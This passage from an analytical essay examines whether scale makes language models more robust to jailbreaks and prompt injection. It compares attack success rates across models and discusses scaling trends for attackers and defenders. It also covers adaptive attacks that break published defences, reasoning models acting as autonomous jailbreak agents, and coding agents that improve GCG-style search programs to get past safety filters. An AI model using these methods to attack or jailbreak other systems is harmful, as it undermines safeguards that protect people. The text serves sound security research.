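Filters cannot explain all of the improvement, since unprotected models have also become more resistant to attack. In the browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded on 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, which belongs to Anthropic's most capable class of models. The difference came from the models themselves, but it is harder to establish whether their capability or their security training caused it.

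There are signs that a model can resist prompt injection well without being equally good at refusing harmful requests. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards and found that it refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, even though it matched or beat Opus 5 at resisting prompt injection. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the models did worse on some tests of harmful requests while becoming substantially more capable, though most of the scores remained very high. If a general understanding of what is harmful drove both behaviours, one would expect them to improve together.

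### Comparisons that separate the causes

In some pairs of models, one cause stays roughly constant while another varies. These comparisons are not controlled experiments like those of Howe and colleagues, who trained models that differed in little other than size, but together they narrow the possible explanations.

| Comparison | Roughly constant | What varies | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
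| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Developer and generation | Size and capability | 1.3%, 1.0% and 0.5% per attempt |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Developer | Capability, training and date | 20.8% and 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | Developer | Capability, training and date | 5.5% and 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | Capability | Developer, including its security training | 20.0% and 2.0% within 15 attempts |
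| Opus 4.8 without and with safeguards | The model | Filters | 31.5% and 0.5% per attempt |

Comparing models from one family and generation comes closest to isolating the effect of capability, because one company built them at about the same time, presumably with similar methods. As the deficit view predicts, the more capable Claude 4.5 models were more robust, and the GPT-5.6 variants below Sol were less robust than Sol. These results support the cautious version of the argument but not the strongest one, because all of these models had safety training, and a company may give its best model more of it.

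The gap between the Claude models also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Dziemian and colleagues required the agent to take the harmful action and hide it from the user. When Haiku took the harmful action, it met the other conditions 41.9% of the time, compared with 37.1% for Sonnet and 23.7% for Opus. Dividing each attack success rate by these figures suggests that Haiku took the harmful action on about 3.1% of attempts, Sonnet on 2.7% and Opus on 2.1%, though these estimates are approximate because some scenarios used only one of the two judges. Opus's attack success rate was 60% lower than Haiku's, but it was only about a third less likely to take the harmful action. The rest of its advantage came from replies that failed to hide the action. Haiku also had reasoning on, while Sonnet and Opus had it off. If reasoning protects against planted instructions, as it seemed to for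 Kimi K2 in the same study, equal settings might have widened the gap again.

Comparing successive models from one developer provides poor evidence about causes, because many things change at once, but it can reveal exceptions. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost exactly as vulnerable as GPT-5.5. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic places it between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on safety tests of coding and computer use. If greater capability reliably made models more robust, such failures to improve should be rare.

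Models from different developers can differ greatly in robustness even when they are about equally capable. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score 63 and 61 on the capability index that Xu and colleagues used, but an attacker with 15 attempts was ten times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5. A two-point difference in capability can't plausibly explain that gap, so it must come from what the developers did or from the test.

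The test's fairness is a concern because Anthropic helped develop the benchmark and published the comparison, and it may have trained its models on similar attacks. In the competition, where participants didn't know which model they were attacking, the Claude and GPT models were close in both capability and attack success rate. The tenfold gap either opened in later generations or partly reflects the choice of attacks. Either way, two models of similar general ability had very different attack success rates on the benchmark.

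Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 are a similar pair. Both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. Part of this gap comes from a difference in testing. Kimi K2 cannot process images, so it was not tested on the computer-use scenarios, where attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time. On tool use alone, Gemini's rate was still 8.9%.

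Attack success rates differ more between developers than between sizes of the same model, which suggests that security work has mattered more than capability so far. This comparison is inconclusive, because the difference between sizes depends on how far apart in capability the models in a family are. A developer could test this much better by giving a small and a large model identical security training, leaving another such pair without any, and having people attack all four with the filters off.

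## Whether attackers gain from scale as well

Attackers can use better models too. Someone trying to break this year's leading model can get help from last year's, and can keep trying for as long as the model is available. On the relative view, a model's robustness depends on the strength of its attackers, just as a chess player's chance of winning depends on the opponent. Progress in AI strengthens both the model and its attackers.

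The relative view fits the record of released models well. Old attacks rarely work on Anthropic's newest models, yet experts could still jailbreak every frontier system that the UK AI Security Institute had tested by late 2025. If attack success depends on how capable the attacker is relative to the target, old attacks should become less effective while new ones keep appearing. The separate-property view can explain the same pattern, since developers train their models on old attacks. But the relative view also predicts, more specifically, that the same attacker should succeed less often as targets become more capable, and that an attacker who improves at the same pace as the targets should succeed about as often as before.

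### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, tested this by having language models attack each other. They later retitled the study *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* and objected under that title to the forecast in *AI 2027*. The February 2026 revision covers more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets. It uses four automated attacks that imitate how people persuade a model to answer a harmful request. More capable models were better attackers and harder targets, and attack success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

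The study measures capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Raw scores are awkward to compare near the top of the scale. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 halves a model's mistakes, while going from 0.50 to 0.55 removes only a tenth of them. The study therefore converts each score p to a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

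A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, and a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. The capability gap is

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

which is positive when the attacker is the more capable of the two. For each target, the researchers then fitted the curve

logit(attack success rate) = k × gap + b.

Here k is how strongly success responds to the gap, and b determines how often an attacker succeeds against an equally capable target. The median values are k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. At that k, doubling the target's odds of answering an exam question correctly divides the odds of a successful attack by about 3.3.

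To forecast how often human attackers will succeed, the study assigns them an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, whose logit is about 2.18. A target that scores 0.80 has a logit of about 1.39, so the gap is 0.79. The right-hand side of the curve's equation is 1.73 × 0.79 − 0.79, or about 0.58, which gives a predicted success rate of 64%. The table gives two other cases.

| Target's score | Gap | Predicted success, k = 1.73 and b = −0.79 | Predicted success, k = 1.45 and b = 1.23 |
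|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 64% | 91% |
| 0.898 (equal to the human) | 0 | 31% | 77% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% | 53% |

The last column is there because the paper's figures don't agree with each other. An appendix lists k and b for each target, and the medians of that list, excluding four unusual targets, are about 1.45 for k and 1.23 for b. The list may be left over from an earlier version, since its caption refers to "both attacks" and the revised study used four. Success falls as the target improves in either column, but an evenly matched attacker succeeds a third of the time in one and three quarters of the time in the other, a difference that would matter to a developer.

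The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between attacker and target. If both improve from 0.80 to 0.95, predicted success stays at 31%. But a released model with fixed parameters becomes more vulnerable as attackers keep improving. With the first set of values, the predicted success rate against a target at 0.80 is 31% for an attacker at 0.80, 65% for one at 0.90 and 87% for one at 0.95. Panfilov and colleagues therefore warn that increasingly capable open models add to the risks for systems already in use.

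They also suggest that attackers of fixed ability, including people, may become ineffective against future models. This supports the version of the deficit view that assumes attackers don't improve.

### How far the curve can be trusted

The evidence that better attackers succeed more often is stronger than the evidence for the forecast about people. Each curve describes one target facing many attackers, so the target's safety training stays the same, and it is fairly safe to attribute differences in success to the attackers' capability. The forecast keeps the attacker fixed and changes the target. More capable targets may also have had better safety training, so some of the difference attributed to capability may come from that training.

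The four unusual targets, all early Llama models, resisted attack far better than their capability predicted. The most likely explanation is dedicated safety training. If training can move a target that far from the curve, then b partly measures what the developer did, and the median describes typical practice among the developers in the sample. A human attacker's success rate against a target at 0.95 might therefore be much higher or lower than 11%, depending on how thorough the target's developer had been.

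The 2026 prompt-injection competition, which used human attackers, provides a rough check on the forecast. Capability and attack success were weakly linked there, but the competitors planted instructions, while the study's attackers used persuasion.

Exam scores are also an indirect measure of what each side needs. Attack success was associated with high scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, which suggests that skill in dealing with people (or with models that imitate them) matters more than skill in physics. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. No comparable exam measures how well a model resists persuasion, so the study uses general capability as a proxy for that too.

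A weak model can become a strong attacker if it is trained to attack. Judging by exam scores, the small model should have been far too weak to mislead GPT-5.1 on maths problems, but its hints did so. The token-swapping attack GCG requires no understanding of language at all. The curve covers attacks that imitate human persuasion, so it is no evidence that a very capable model would resist a search that uses its own parameters.

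### Compute against compute

For an attack that is only a search, computing power is a more natural measure of the attacker's strength than exam scores. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. They then compared how much compute the attacker and defender each needed.

Their main example is the spam task. For Pythia models of several sizes, they worked out how much compute GCG needed to reach an attack success rate of 2%, and how this changed as the defender spent more on adversarial training. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, the trend for each model was roughly a straight line, which means that

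attack compute needed ≈ c × (defence compute)^s,

where s is the slope of the line and c depends on the model. If s were 1, doubling the spending on defence would double the attacker's bill, and neither side would gain when both doubled. At every size tested, s was below 1. The attacker could therefore spend less than twice as much and still break the model as often as before.

If s were 0.5, to take a hypothetical value, a defender who used four times as much compute would only double the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. An attacker who also used four times as much would have twice what was needed, and could use the rest to succeed more often. If both sides increased their compute a hundredfold, the attacker would have ten times what was needed.

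The calculation changes if the defender also moves to a larger model. In the experiments, the lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, so attacks needed more compute for a given amount of defence, which corresponds to a larger c in the formula. With s at 0.5 and both sides using four times as much compute, the larger model would have to at least double c for the defender to keep up. If it raised c by only half, the attacker would need three times as much compute as before but have four times as much, and so would still gain an advantage. If it tripled c, the attacker would need six times as much and fall behind.

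Howe and colleagues say that if the lines keep moving this way, sufficiently large models with adversarial training could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This is the most hopeful result for defenders in the comparison, but it depends on an extrapolation. The shift has to continue well beyond the largest model tested and be large enough to make up for a slope below 1. The developer also has to keep increasing adversarial training as its models grow, so the forecast is not about scale alone.

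The attacker has to keep using the attack that the defender trained against. When the researchers used a different attack or put the adversarial string somewhere else, the slope was even worse for the defender. They tested only one simple form of adversarial training, mostly on classifiers. They mention faster ways of finding adversarial examples during training, which could improve the slope. Companies also use filters that the experiment left out.

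Earlier results from the same research were different. In October 2024, Gleave reported that doubling the spending on adversarial training did double the attacker's cost, but that the defender had to spend orders of magnitude more than the attacker to begin with. He called the balance "very offense dominated". So a defender can be losing because it starts far behind or because it falls further behind as both sides spend more.

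The defender's initial disadvantage may be less serious than it sounds. The developer trains a model once, whereas GCG in these experiments had to search again for every email. An attacker who wanted to get a million spam emails past the filter would have to run the search a million times, unless one string worked on many of them. But an attacker who needs only one success, such as instructions for a weapon, has to run it only once. Gleave also pointed out that larger models are harder but more valuable to exploit, which gives attackers a reason to spend more on attacking them.

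### Attacks designed for one defence

Developers usually have to release a defence before they know which attacks it will face, and attackers can study it before they attack. An adaptive attack is one designed or optimised against a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

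The automated attacks all relied on existing ideas. A program proposes prompts, scores how close each comes to working, and uses the best ones to propose more. In one version, a language model suggests changes to the best prompts. In another, the researchers keep training the attacking model on its own results. They chose the method that seemed most likely to work against each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
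|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to screen for planted instructions | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

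Attacks from an existing collection had worked on MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time. The defended model did not change between the two tests, so the rise from 2% to 96% came entirely from the attacker. This strongly supports the claim that a success rate depends on both the attacker and the model being attacked.

The defences may still have been useful, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not study how much effort each attack took. A defence that turns a one-minute job into a week's work would score badly on their test. They argue that a few days of computing on ordinary hardware is no real barrier, unlike a good cipher, which no existing computer can break. That standard is reasonable for a system that guards something very valuable. For many other uses, making attacks harder may be enough, and the researchers themselves say filters are useful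 against unsophisticated attackers.

The test conditions also helped the attacker. The program that attacked the filters could see how confident each filter was that a prompt was malicious, which a company could keep secret. The defences stayed fixed during the attacks, whereas a company running its own model can retrain it or block an account after noticing an attack.

The results for trained defences fit what Howe and colleagues found about how protection against one attack carries over to others. According to Nasr and colleagues, research on image classifiers showed that adversarial training makes a model meaningfully robust only if new attacks are optimised against it during training, and only against the kind of attack used. Developers who want to train this way need a program that reliably finds attacks.

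In 2025, people were still better than programs at breaking the defences of language models. On a selected set of defences and tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while people in a competition with more than 500 participants succeeded every time. A task counted as broken if any participant broke it, so this compares one program with a crowd. With image classifiers, simple programs had broken defences far more effectively than any person could.

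This difference matters for the relative view. If the best attacks depend on human ingenuity, attackers do not automatically improve when models do, because the number of clever people grows slowly. A developer with a more capable model and more safety training could then pull ahead. But if AI systems can supply the ingenuity, attackers benefit from the same progress as everyone else.

### AI systems as attackers

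There is already evidence that attackers can gain from scale. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a written instruction to jailbreak other models. The models then planned and carried out conversations with nine widely used target models without further help. The researchers conclude that jailbreaking has become inexpensive and doesn't require expertise.

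Its headline figure is an attack success rate of 97.14% "across all model combinations". The test had 70 harmful requests, and 68 of 70 is 97.14%, so the figure probably means that for 68 of the requests at least one attacker got at least one target to answer, not that one model has a 97% chance of breaking another. There were 36 pairings of attacker and target. If each had only a 10% chance of success on a given request, independently of the others, at least one would succeed about 98% of the time. The result shows that a person with access to several attackers and targets can get answers to almost all the requests, but it is weak evidence of how well any one target resists attack.

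AI systems can also improve the programs that search for attacks. For *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents such as Claude Code more than 30 published attack programs, their results and a way to score new programs. All the published programs were derived from GCG or related to it. In each round the agent read the earlier results, wrote a new version of the search program rather than writing adversarial prompts itself, ran it with a fixed amount of compute and used the outcome to plan the next version.

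One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that screens messages for safety. The agent developed its programs on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published program got 47.5% of these past the filter, and the best programs from two runs of the agent got 75% and 80%.

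In the other, more surprising main result, the agent worked on three small models unrelated to the final target and tried to make them output random strings of tokens. The resulting program then succeeded on all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers had trained it to resist prompt injection. The best earlier program succeeded on 82% of the cases, even after automatic tuning. The agent had evidently found a better way of searching, rather than a quirk of one model.

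So far, the agents have mostly made progress by combining and adjusting parts of existing programs based on published ideas, and they have rarely come up with new ones. They also depended heavily on the library. The researchers measured how far a program still was from forcing the desired output, so lower numbers are better. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 with the whole library but only 2.12 when it started from GCG alone, even though it could search the internet. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03.

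AI agents are also less successful against messier targets. *Claudini* cites AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark in which agents try to break 75 defences for image classifiers. The best agents broke 75% of the defences that were written as exercises but only 21% of those from real research.

Another limit is that this kind of search needs the target's parameters, so outsiders can run it on any open model but not directly on a closed one such as Claude or GPT. They can still write prompts against an open model and try them on a closed one. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks, measured how well prompts built for one model worked on another. The best method had an average success rate of about 43% on the second model, and prompts from several methods worked better there than on the model they were built for. The review warns that once attackers have access to advanced models, weaker models without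 comparable safeguards face greater risk.

That risk is greatest for organisations that can't keep up, such as a small company that built its product on a model from two years ago. Leading developers are better placed because they can run the same agents on their own models before release, with full access to the parameters and more compute than most attackers have, and then use the results for adversarial training. *Claudini* recommends running such agents as the minimum test for any new defence. Whether this helps defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly a model learns from each new attack and how broadly that learning generalises. Larger models did better on both in the experiments of Howe and colleagues.
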